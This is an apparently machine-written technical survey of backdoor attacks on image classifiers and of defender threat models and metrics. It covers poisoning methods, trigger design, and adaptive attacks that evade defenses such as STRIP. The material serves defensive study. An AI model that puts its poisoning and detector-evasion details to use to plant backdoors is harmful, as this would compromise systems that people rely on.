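# Threat models and defender settings for neural network backdoor defense

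## What is a backdoor, and how does one get into a model?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern or property that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs the network behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. In a face recognition system, for example, the trigger might be a particular pair of glasses, and the system would identify anyone wearing them as the same authorized employee. Some papers call backdoors "trojans." Research on them dates from 2017, and most of it concerns image classifiers.

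Some defenders hold the training data and can search it for tampered examples. Others have downloaded a finished model without its training data, or can only send inputs to a model on someone else's server. Which of these defenders has a chance of finding a backdoor depends largely on how it got in, so we describe the attack first.

### Classification and training

An image classifier assigns a grid of pixel values to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a few types of traffic sign. It computes the class through a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear functions in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and they determine the class it assigns to a given image.

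To train a model, the trainer runs it on a large collection of labeled images, uses a loss function to measure how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts its weights in many small steps that lower the loss. The trainer then tests the model on labeled images kept out of training and counts how many it gets right.

This procedure does not distinguish a feature that belongs to a class from one that merely appears with its label. If every training image with a yellow square in the corner has the label "speed limit", the square predicts that label very well and is easy to learn.

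### The BadNets attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, turned this into an attack, and most later attacks by poisoned data build on theirs. Their attacker is a firm that a user pays to train a network. The user sends the training data and the network's architecture (the number, size and type of its layers), gets weights back, and accepts them if the model is accurate enough on images that the attacker has never seen. In its basic form the attack has four steps:

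1. The attacker chooses a target class and a trigger. The trigger consists of a pattern $p$, which holds the pixels that will appear, and a mask $m$, which marks where they go.
2. The attacker picks some training images from other classes and stamps the trigger on them.
3. The attacker changes the labels of the stamped images to the target class.
4. The attacker trains the network on the mixture of stamped and untouched images in the usual way.

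Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the stamping step as

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\hat{x}$ the stamped one, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a patch of 3 by 3 pixels on an image of 32 by 32, the mask is 1 at nine positions and 0 at the other 1,015.

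Values between 0 and 1 mix the two images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used such mixtures in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* to make triggers that a person would overlook. They blended a pair of sunglasses into photographs of faces at a strength of 0.2 for training, then attacked the trained system with the glasses at full strength. With 57 poisoned photographs in the training data, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded. The pattern in the training data can therefore be much fainter than the one the attacker later uses.

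Gu and colleagues first experimented on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as one of the triggers. They tried all 90 ways of making a network label one digit as another. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, which was right 99.5% of the time. They failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of stamped digits. These experiments depart from the four steps in two small ways, both of which are possible for a dishonest trainer. The attacker added stamped copies and left the originals in place, and in some runs had to adjust the training settings before the training error would settle.

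The researchers also tested the attack on traffic signs, a harder task. They trained three networks, each with a different trigger: a Post-it-sized sticker showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The networks misclassified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with the stickers as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a baseline network with no backdoor. However, the network with the bomb trigger correctly classified only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the baseline. A user who checked only average accuracy would have accepted that network, though checking each class might have raised doubts. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

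### Four measurements

Two numbers describe how much of the training data the attacker has altered. Let $D$ be the training set after the attack and $D_p$ the poisoned samples in it, and let the subscript $k$ pick out the images that now have label $k$. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define both quantities:

$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{|D_p|}{|D|} \qquad\qquad \text{class poisoning rate} = \frac{|D_{p,k}|}{|D_k|}$$

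The poisoning rate and the class poisoning rate can differ widely. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in much of this research, has 50,000 training images, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker takes 2,500 images from the nine classes other than the target class, adds the trigger to them and relabels them as the target class. The set still holds 50,000 images, so the poisoning rate is 5%. But the target class now has 7,500 images, of which 2,500 are poisoned, so the class poisoning rate is one third. A defender who inspects the data class by class and expects only a few poisoned images in each would be wrong about the target class.

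Much lower poisoning rates can be enough. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with only 75 of 50,000 images poisoned (0.15%).

The other two numbers describe the trained model $f$. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs, from outside the target class, that it assigns to the target class. With $T(x)$ for an input after stamping, $y$ for its true class and $t$ for the target class:

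$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y] \qquad\qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t]$$

The condition $y \neq t$ matters because an image that already belongs to the target class should get that label with or without a trigger. Turner and colleagues include the condition, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits it. Suppose a model ignores the trigger and correctly classifies every image in a test set of ten equal classes. Its attack success rate is 0% with the condition and 10% without it. The difference is small for a strong attack, but when testing a claim that a backdoor has been removed, omitting the condition can make complete removal look partial.

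### Dirty-label and clean-label attacks

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned samples. Anyone who looks at a stamped frog labeled "airplane" can see that the label is wrong. To show how easily such images can be found, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted examples. They used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of which were poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits contained about 20 poisoned images, while a random 300 would have contained fewer than one on average.

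In a clean-label attack, the attacker stamps the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. A person checking the data would see airplanes labeled as airplanes. Stamping alone usually fails because the model can already recognize an airplane by its shape, so learning the trigger helps it very little. Even when a quarter of the target class was stamped, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

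Turner and colleagues addressed this by making the poisoned images harder to recognize before stamping them with the trigger. One of their two methods uses adversarial perturbations, small changes to the pixels that raise the loss of a separate, already trained model while a person still sees the same object. Because the image's usual features are now misleading, the trigger is the easiest way for the model being trained to get the label right. With 75 such images, the attack success rate went above 50% for half of the classes. When the researchers measured the model's loss on the poisoned images with the trigger removed, it stayed high through the end of training, which is consistent with the model relying on the trigger.

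The clean-label attack is easier to disrupt than a dirty-label attack. Random flips and crops, a routine part of training, made a trigger in one corner of the image nearly useless until the attackers repeated it in all four. With a fainter trigger, they needed about 300 poisoned images, which is 6% of the target class and 0.6% of the whole training set. Papers on clean-label attacks often report the percentage of the target class, and mistaking it for the percentage of the whole set overstates the poisoning rate tenfold on CIFAR-10.

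Here is the 50,000-image example again, with the same 2,500 poisoned images planted in different ways:

| How the attacker plants them | Size of training set | Poisoning rate | Images with target label | Class poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamps and relabels images from other classes | 50,000 | 5% | 7,500 | 33% |
| Adds stamped, relabeled copies and keeps the originals | 52,500 | 4.8% | 7,500 | 33% |
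| Stamps images of the target class, labels unchanged | 50,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 50% |

### Fixed and input-specific triggers

So far, the attacker has put the same pattern on every image. A fixed trigger like this is convenient for the attacker, but it also lets a defender search for a single small change that makes the model put all sorts of images into one class.

Nguyen and Tran removed that regularity. In their attack, a second neural network, the generator, takes each image as input and produces a trigger for that image alone. They trained the generator and the classifier together so that a trigger made for one image would do nothing on another. Each training image had a 10% chance of receiving its own trigger and the target label, and a 10% chance of receiving another image's trigger and keeping its correct label. Otherwise it was unchanged. Another term in the loss penalized the generator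 for giving similar triggers to different images. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.3% and clean accuracy was 94.7%. The classifier still labeled 88.2% of images correctly when they carried another image's trigger, so the triggers are mostly specific to their images.

The recipe requires the attacker to control the training itself. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) notes that input-specific triggers tend to require access to the training algorithm and suit an attacker who gives away pretrained models, while an insider who can alter only the data can still use a fixed trigger.

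### The ways in

Poisoning the training data requires the least from an attacker. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the model's architecture nor the rest of the training set. They achieved an attack success rate above 90% by adding about 50 poisoned photographs to about 600,000. One dishonest member of a data-collection team could add that many, and an outsider can post poisoned images online and wait for someone to collect them.

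A dishonest trainer has far more freedom because they control the data, the labels and the loss function. The victim may have paid for the training or may have downloaded a pretrained model and adapted it. Gu and colleagues tested the second case with a backdoored US traffic-sign network, which they had trained to give signs with the trigger a random wrong label. After they retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, the new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

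The attacker can also change weights directly. In the same experiment, Gu and colleagues found the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean ones also fell, to 68.3%. Abbasi and colleagues give direct weight changes a category of their own, which includes attacks that plant a backdoor by flipping a single bit in a deployed model. Guo and colleagues had left such changes out of their 2021 survey as inflexible and of limited interest, a judgment that is now outdated. An attacker may prefer changing weights to poisoning because, according to *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), poisoning can give itself away when patterns other than the intended trigger also work and the model's ordinary mistakes shift toward the target class.

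The last route is malicious code. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) lists attacks that tamper with the loss calculation and others that attach an extra module to the network. Code that stamps and relabels images in memory during training could plant the BadNets backdoor while leaving the stored dataset clean. An attacker can also use the architecture itself, as in *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022), which builds a generator of input-specific triggers into it.

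Only the first of these routes necessarily leaves evidence in the dataset. With the others, a defender may have only the model to examine. White-box access lets the defender read the model's weights and internal activations, while query access, also called black-box access, only lets them submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be a score for every class or just the top label.

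## Who controls the data, the training and the model?

A threat model states what the attacker knows and can do, and what resources the defender has. Researchers describe threat models in several ways, and sometimes use the same word for opposite situations. The simplest descriptions start with what a user gets from someone else.

### Third-party data, platforms and models

Li and colleagues distinguish three scenarios: a user trains a model on somebody else's dataset, has a model trained on somebody else's platform, or adopts somebody else's finished model. For each, they list who controls the training data, the training schedule (how the training runs), the model, and the inference pipeline (the steps an input passes through when the model is in use).

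| What comes from a third party | Attacker controls | Defender controls |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Training data | Training data, schedule, model, inference pipeline |
| Training platform | Training data, schedule | Trained model, inference pipeline |
| Finished model | Training data, schedule, model | Inference pipeline, and the model if they have its files |

The user of a training platform supplies clean data and a model architecture. A dishonest platform can tamper with the data, but the user would notice if it changed the architecture. Li and colleagues suggest that the user fine-tune the returned model (train it a little further) on a small clean dataset of their own. A user who kept a copy of the data they sent would have far more clean data than that, and might lack only the computing power to train on it.

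Guo and colleagues divide attackers into those with full control, who run the training, and those with partial control, who can only insert samples into the training data and may or may not choose their labels. Dishonest platforms and model suppliers have full control, so their victims can act only on the finished model and its inputs. A defender can search the training data for poisoned samples only under partial control, where someone other than the attacker does the training.

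The person who holds the training data may not be the person who uses the model. Suppose an honest company trains a model on images from the web, some of them poisoned, and sells it. The attacker had only partial control, but the customer has no training data to search. Guo and colleagues allow for this case by letting the trainer and the user each act as a defender. The table above has no row for this customer because it always pairs a weaker attacker with a better-placed defender.

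Fine-tuning causes a similar problem. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who downloads a pretrained model and trains a new classifier on top of it with data from outside sources. The user can search the new data but not the pretraining data, and a backdoor could come from either.

### Six attack surfaces

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by where the attacker gets in. Three of its six "attack surfaces" (data collection, outsourcing and pretrained models) roughly match the table's rows. The other three (code poisoning, collaborative learning and post-deployment attacks) put defenders in positions that the table doesn't cover.

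In code poisoning, the attacker tampers with a software library that many people use for training, and needs no access to anyone's data or model. A victim may own clean data, train on their own computers and still end up with a backdoored model. The library is hard to check because the code that computes the loss can be tens of thousands of lines long.

In collaborative learning, many participants train a shared model without revealing their data. In federated learning, the best-known form, a server sends the current model to the participants, who train it on their own data and return the new weights. The server then combines the weights, for instance by averaging them. A defender who runs the server can read the shared model's weights but never sees the training images, and may have no clean images for testing. Gao and colleagues describe an experiment in which one dishonest participant,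 chosen for a single round, gave the shared model a backdoor with an attack success rate of 100%, though the rate fell as training continued.

A post-deployment attack changes the weights of a model that is already in use, for example by disturbing the memory of a server that the attacker and victim share. In one experiment on a CIFAR-10 network, changing 84 bits out of 88 million created a backdoor, although the researchers only identified which bits to change and did not carry out the memory attack. Inspecting the model before deployment would not reveal such a backdoor, because the weights would still be clean.

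### White-box for whom?

Many researchers summarize a threat model as "white-box", "gray-box" or "black-box", meaning full, partial or minimal access, but they do not agree on whose access the words describe.

Papers differ on whether "white-box" and "black-box" describe the attacker's access or the defender's. Cinà and colleagues apply the terms to the attacker, as do Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020) in *HaS-Nets*, while Guo and colleagues apply them to the defense. Suppose a company trains a network dishonestly and lets customers use it only through a query interface. The attacker knows and controls everything, while the defender has only query access, so the case is white-box under the first usage and black-box under the second.

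Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses in *SoK*, use each label to describe the attacker and the defender together. White-box means that both have full access to the data, the training and the weights, and black-box means that both have very little. Everything else is gray-box, including the dishonest company and its customers, and a defender who has a model's weights but not its training data. Nearly 60% of the defenses they reviewed act after training, so gray-box covers a large part of the field and the label is not very informative.

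The meaning of "white-box" can change even within one survey. Gao and colleagues use it to describe the attacker's access when they compare attacks and the defender's access when they compare defenses. They list Neural Cleanse, a method of trigger reconstruction, as black-box, although its search uses gradients, which normally require the model's weights to compute. These gradients show how a small change to each pixel would alter the output. Li and colleagues instead call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the training set.

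Calling an attacker "black-box" can also understate what they know. Cinà and colleagues note that the term covers attackers who collect similar data, train a stand-in model on it and design their attack against that model. It is clearer to use such terms only for the defender's access to the model and to state what the attacker knows.

### Seven items that describe a defender

For each defense, Abad and colleagues also recorded what the defender knows about the model and the attack, what data and extra models the defender has, and whether the defender can retrain the model or filter its inputs. Together with the time of action and the aim, these details reduce to the seven items of a defender setting. These items can differ greatly between defenses, as two examples show.

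Ali and colleagues designed their defense, HaS-Nets, for a user who trains on data from unreliable sources. In each round of training, the user briefly trains the network on a small clean set and measures how the loss on each suspect sample changes. The next round excludes samples that score poorly.

*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the defender is a user who has downloaded a finished model. The user retrains it on clean images, some with random noise added, then runs the original and retrained networks on the same inputs and sets aside those on which they disagree. Many of these should contain the trigger. The user then trains a third network to imitate the trigger, adds the imitation to clean images with correct labels, and retrains the first two networks on them.

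| Item | Ali and colleagues | Veldanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time of action | During training | After training, and again while the model is in use |
| Training data | All of it, including the poisoned samples | None |
| Model access | Full, because the defender trains the model | White-box |
| Clean data | 2% to 15% of the amount of training data | A small validation set |
| Prior knowledge of the attack | Usually assumes that less than 2% of the data is poisoned | No assumptions about the trigger's size or shape, or a single target class |
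| Other resources | Computing power for extra training in every round | The stream of incoming inputs, and unlimited computing power |
| Aim | Keep the backdoor from forming | Remove the backdoor and catch triggered inputs |

Describing a set of clean images as "small" is vague without a number. For CIFAR-10, 2% to 15% of the training data is 1,000 to 7,500 clean images, and the upper figure is more than the dataset normally has for any one class.

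Researchers often build prior knowledge about the backdoor into a defense without listing it as a requirement, so it is easy to overlook. Veldanda and colleagues point out that several earlier defenses assume a small trigger of regular shape, a few neurons that respond only to the trigger, or a single target class. An attacker can break each of these assumptions. Gao and colleagues describe a removal method whose user must know that the model has a backdoor and what size and shape the trigger is, none of which is known to someone who has just downloaded a model.

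Researchers also disagree about how much computing power to grant the defender. Veldanda and colleagues set no limit because they think the user mainly lacks good data. Gao and colleagues argue that people who outsource training do so because they lack computing power or expertise, so a defense for them should require little of either. They mention a detector that must be trained on, for example, 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models. This detector needs only query access to the model it examines, so it would seem undemanding if described by model access alone.

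A defender who acts after deployment can have evidence that wasn't available earlier, because an attacker who uses a backdoor has to send triggered inputs through the deployed model, where the defender can collect them. Veldanda and colleagues report that retraining before deployment lowered the attack success rate to between about 0% and 43%, depending on the attack, and that also using the suspicious inputs collected after deployment lowered it to between 0% and 3%. Acting late can therefore help, although the attacker may already have succeeded several times by then.

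### Four defenders facing the same backdoor

Suppose again that an attacker has stamped a 3-by-3-pixel patch on 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled them as the target class, "airplane." Four defenders would see very different things.

**The trainer** has the 50,000 images and no others. Of these, 7,500 have the label "airplane", and the other nine classes have about 4,722 each. A trainer who knows that every class should contain 5,000 could suspect tampering from the counts alone. A clean-label attack would not change the counts. The trainer can also train a model and study how it responds to each image, but nothing marks which third of the images labeled "airplane" is poisoned.

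**The downloader** has the finished model and 2,500 clean images, 250 from each class, none of which contains the trigger. The model has about 11 million weights if it is the same size as the one in the bit-flipping experiment. The downloader can look for traces of the backdoor in the weights and activations, or search for a change to the images that makes the model label all sorts of them as airplanes.

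**The customer** can only query the model. If they knew that the trigger was a 3 by 3 patch in which each pixel is black or white, they could try every pattern in every position on one image with 460,800 queries. If the pixels can have any color, there are about $10^{65}$ possible patterns for each position. Patterns close to the trigger may also work, which makes the search easier, but blind guessing is still impractical.

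**The operator** runs the model and watches the incoming images. None of them contains the trigger before the first attack. If the attacker then uses the backdoor in one of every 10,000 images, the operator has to notice that one. Only the trainer and the operator ever have an image with the real trigger.

### Why there is no single ranking

It is tempting to rank these defenders from best to worst placed. Write $R(A)$ for everything that defender $A$ can see, change and spend, including whatever they correctly know about the attack. Defender $A$ can use a defense if its requirements $N$ are all in that collection, so that $N \subseteq R(A)$. Hence

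$$R(B) \subseteq R(A) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A \text{ can use every defense that } B \text{ can use.}$$

A defender who downloads the model has an advantage over a customer who sees only its outputs, even if both have the same clean images and computing power. The downloader has the weights and can also run the model to get its outputs, while the customer can't recover the weights just by reading a few outputs.

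The trainer and the downloader can't be ranked in this way because each has something the other lacks. The trainer has the poisoned samples and, after training on them, the weights of a backdoored model. The downloader has 2,500 images that are certain to be clean. Some defenses depend on having one or the other. Settings are therefore only partly ordered, since in some pairs neither defender is better placed.

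The trainer can't make up the difference with clean images by selecting at random from the training set. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a random sample of 2,500 images would contain about 125 poisoned ones, and even a sample of 100 would have only a 0.6% chance of containing none. A person could go through the images and keep those with correct labels, which would work against the dirty-label attack in the example but take many hours. In a clean-label attack, the person would have to spot the trigger itself.

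Li and colleagues argue that because the defender's control shrinks across their three scenarios, from datasets to platforms to finished models, a defense designed for a later scenario can also be used in an earlier one. A trainer can indeed set the data aside after training and treat the model as if it had been downloaded. However, their example of a defense for the platform scenario is fine-tuning on clean data, which a trainer who got every image from a third party may not have.

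The claim holds if the trainer has the same 2,500 clean images and as much computing power as the downloader, because the trainer then has everything the downloader has. Abad and colleagues in effect assume the trainer has clean data, since they give the defender clean held-out data under every threat model, which they describe as standard in the literature. This assumption is reasonable for a company that can photograph and label its own test images, but less so for someone whose only images come from the suspect source.

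The ranking also leaves out the defender's goal. A trainer may want to discard poisoned images, while a downloader may want to decide whether to use a model at all. The result of one task doesn't replace the result of the other, even if the defender had more resources to produce it.

### What the attacker knows about the defense

A threat model should also state whether the attacker knows about the defense. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers who study attackers that relabel images in someone else's training set usually assume that nobody is looking for these attackers. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, knows the defense and designs the backdoor with it in mind.

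Ali and colleagues showed how little knowledge this can take. One of their targets was STRIP, a method of input filtering. STRIP perturbs each incoming image in several ways and rejects it if the model's answers remain too certain, because a trigger tends to force the same confident answer every time. The researchers avoided this by making the labels of the poisoned samples less certain. With $N$ classes and a chosen confidence $\varepsilon$, the label gives the target class a probability of $\varepsilon$ and every other class

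$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{N-1}.$$

For ten classes and a confidence of 0.4, "airplane" gets 0.4 and the other nine classes get about 0.067 each. Airplane is still the most likely class, so the trigger still works, but the model learns to predict it less confidently. The attack success rate against STRIP was 99%. The attacker in this experiment controlled a small share of the training data and did not know STRIP's settings, so understanding the defense's general idea was enough. The attack needs a dataset that stores labels as probabilities, but ordinary image datasets store one class per image.

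An attacker who controls the training can also use the same knowledge to add a term to the loss function that penalizes the signs the defense uses to detect a backdoor. The network then learns the backdoor and learns to suppress those signs at the same time. Gao and colleagues cite attacks of this kind that got past STRIP, Neural Cleanse and two methods that search the training data for poisoned samples. They expect strong adaptive attackers to break new defenses soon after publication, unless those defenses come with a mathematical guarantee.

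The attacker may also know the defender's clean data. Ali and colleagues let their attacker see the clean set but not alter it. Cinà and colleagues recommend evaluating defenses against attackers with complete knowledge of the system. Such attackers are often unrealistic, but they show the worst case. Only about 58% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed consider any adaptive attacker.

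## What counts as success: detecting, reconstructing, removing or filtering?

The defender's aim, the last item in a defender setting, determines what a defense produces. Some defenses report whether a model has a backdoor, while others produce a changed model or a list of suspicious images, so a score of 95% can mean very different things depending on the aim.

| Aim | What goes in | What comes out | Usual scores |
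|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a backdoor | A model, often with clean images | A verdict or a suspicion score | True and false positive rates, area under the ROC curve |
| Reconstruct the trigger | A model, usually with clean images | A pattern and a mask | Likeness to the real trigger, attack success rate when applied |
| Remove the backdoor | A model, usually with clean images | A changed model | Attack success rate, clean accuracy |
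| Find poisoned samples | The training set | A list of suspected samples | Precision, recall |
| Filter inputs | Each input to a model in use | The input accepted, rejected or repaired | Detection rate, false alarm rate, delay |

Researchers can compute all these scores because they planted the backdoor and know the trigger. A real defender who downloads a model and owns some clean images can compute very few, such as the model's clean accuracy and the number of clean images a filter rejects. Without the trigger, they can't measure the attack success rate, so they have to rely on published tests of the same defense on other models.

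### A verdict on a model

A detector can miss a backdoored model or flag a clean one. Let TP and FN be the numbers of backdoored models it flags and misses, and FP and TN the numbers of clean models it flags and passes. Then

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad\qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

The same two rates apply to detectors of poisoned samples and triggered inputs. A good detector has a true positive rate near 1 and a false positive rate near 0.

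Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag the model if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

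A good area under the curve doesn't show where to set the threshold. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) examined MNTD, a detector that is itself a neural network trained on thousands of clean and backdoored models. MNTD had a good area under the curve, but with the threshold set at the training models' median score, it correctly classified only 50% to 53% of a test set that was half clean and half backdoored. In one run the median score was −4.69 for the training models and 15.70 for the test models, so the threshold would flag nearly every test model.

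The area also depends on which models the researchers test. Qiu and colleagues tried MNTD on a different architecture, with clean models trained for 100 epochs and backdoored models trained for 50. The area fell to 0.13, which means MNTD usually gave the clean models higher scores.

Cross entropy is a stricter measure. It requires the detector to output a probability $p_i$ that model $i$ has a backdoor, and compares it with the truth $y_i$, which is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one:

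$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\bigr]$$

Lower cross entropy is better. Suppose half the models are backdoored, and a detector assigns a backdoor probability of 0.999 to each of them and 0.99 to each clean one. The area under its curve is a perfect 1, but its cross entropy is about 2.30, far worse than the 0.69 of a detector that assigns 0.5 to everything. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports both measures. It describes the area as a measure of how well a detector separates the two groups, and cross entropy as a measure of both accuracy and calibration, meaning how realistic the detector's probabilities are.

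### A reconstructed trigger

Trigger reconstruction produces a pattern that makes the model assign many images to one class. Researchers can compare this pattern with the real trigger, or apply it to clean images and measure its attack success rate, but the two tests can give conflicting results.

Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, ran Neural Cleanse, a reconstruction method, on a face recognition network whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses. The patterns it found had the wrong size, shape and color. Patterns that look unlike the trigger can still activate the backdoor, so they can give a defender evidence that some small change can control the model, but they are a poor guide to what to look for in incoming photographs.

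A high attack success rate for the reconstructed trigger does not prove that a model has a backdoor either, because clean models have weak spots too. ABS, a detector that looks for single neurons with a strong influence on one class, reconstructs a trigger for each suspicious neuron and flags the model if any of these triggers works on more than 88% of images. Qiu and colleagues tested it on a backdoored CIFAR-10 network whose attacker had kept the weights close to those of a clean one. The real trigger worked on 99.8% of images. The best reconstructed trigger worked on 56.0% for the backdoored network and 57.7% for the clean one.

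Some of these weak spots come from the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, describes "natural" trojans, which form when a model learns a shortcut such as associating cows with grass. An attacker who finds the shortcut may be able to exploit it. Flagging such a model is a mistake if the goal is to detect tampering, but arguably correct if it is to decide whether the model is safe to use.

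### A repaired model

A successful repair brings the attack success rate close to zero and leaves clean accuracy about where it was. Neither measure is enough on its own. If the target class is "airplane", a model that labels every image "frog" has an attack success rate of 0%. Abad and colleagues got a similar result when they tested a defense called AIBD on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the average attack success rate was 0.0%, and the average clean accuracy was 3.5%.

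Some papers combine attack success and clean accuracy into one score. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses a "Defense Efficacy Rate" that approaches 1 as the defense removes the backdoor while preserving accuracy. Any combined score fixes in advance how much accuracy loss is acceptable for a given drop in attack success, although that should depend on what the model is for. Another approach is to limit the accuracy loss. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) prunes the network (removes parts of it) until clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%.

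They also measured the attack success rate on a matching clean model, using the same triggered images. This gives a baseline, because a sticker that covers part of an object can cause ordinary mistakes, some of which land in the target class. If a clean model puts 3% of triggered images in the target class, a repaired model that also puts 3% there shows no remaining effect of the backdoor.

Even a failed attack can leave the user with a wrong answer. Suppose a repaired model is given 100 stop signs with the trigger, and the attacker wants them labeled as speed-limit signs. The model labels 3 as speed-limit signs, 40 as yield signs and 57 as stop signs. Its attack success rate is only 3%, but it gets 43 signs wrong. *BDFirewall* (2025), which repairs inputs before they reach the model, also reports accuracy on triggered inputs, measured against their original labels. That accuracy would be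 57% in this example.

### Flagged training samples

For a list of suspected training samples, recall is the share of poisoned samples that are on the list, which is the same as the true positive rate. Precision is the share of the list that is really poisoned:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, 2,500 of the 50,000 images are poisoned. A detector that flags 95% of the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones flags 2,375 of each, so its recall is 95% and its precision is 50%. Losing 2,375 of the 47,500 clean images does little harm. The 125 poisoned images it missed are a bigger problem, because the BadNets attack worked on this dataset with only 75.

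A detector with 95% recall may still leave the backdoor almost intact. The convincing test is to discard the flagged images, train a new model and measure its attack success rate. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) evaluates the model by clean accuracy and attack success rate, and the flagged samples by true and false positive rates.

### A million inputs

A filter examines each input while the model is in use. Its detection rate is the share of triggered inputs it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Filtering also adds delay. STRIP, for example, runs the model on several altered copies of every input, and Gao and colleagues describe a slower defense that takes a vote among, for instance, 1,000 models for each input. Such a delay might be acceptable for sorting photographs overnight, but not for a car that has to recognize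 a sign before reaching it.

Suppose a backdoored model receives a million inputs, 100 of which contain the trigger. Without a defense, all 100 attacks succeed. The defender could use a filter that catches 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Alternatively, the defender could repair the model, which reduces the attack success rate to 5% but lowers clean accuracy by two percentage points.

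| | No defense | Filter | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Clean inputs refused | 0 | 49,995 | 0 |
| Extra errors on clean inputs | 0 | 0 | 19,998 |

The filter raises 50,090 alarms, of which 95 are real attacks and the rest are ordinary images. With about one attack in every 527 alarms, a person who reviewed them all might soon stop looking carefully.

Both defenses let five attacks through, so the choice between them depends on what a refusal and an error cost. Let these costs be $c_r$ and $c_e$. If we ignore the few refused inputs that the model would have gotten wrong anyway, the filter is cheaper when

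$$49{,}995\,c_r < 19{,}998\,c_e \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c_r < 0.4\,c_e.$$

A filter that refuses suspicious inputs is probably better than a repaired model for face recognition at an office door, where a refused employee may only have to show a badge to a guard, while an error could admit the wrong person. A car can't wait for a person to check a road sign, and if it brakes suddenly when the model refuses to classify one, the repaired model is probably better.

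The loss from a successful attack, $c_a$, determines whether either defense is worth using. Each prevents 95 attacks, so the filter is worth using if $c_a$ is more than about 526 times $c_r$, and the repair is worth using if $c_a$ is more than about 211 times $c_e$. If attacks are rare and do little harm, the defender loses less by leaving the backdoor in place.

Real defenses rarely let the same number of attacks through. Veldanda and Garg tested several on the same backdoors. They report clean accuracy and attack success rate for the repairs and, for STRIP, the share of attacks missed when it rejects 3% of clean inputs. The next table applies their results for one sunglasses backdoor to the same million inputs. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that clean images activate least, then trains the network a little further. The other two repairs reconstruct triggers and retrain the model on correctly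 labeled images containing them.

| Defense | Clean inputs refused or newly misclassified | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | about 7,100 errors | 96 |
| Neural Cleanse, retraining on one reconstructed trigger | about 21,500 errors | 38 |
| Retraining on many reconstructed triggers | about 202,500 errors | 2 |
| STRIP | about 30,000 refusals | 10 |

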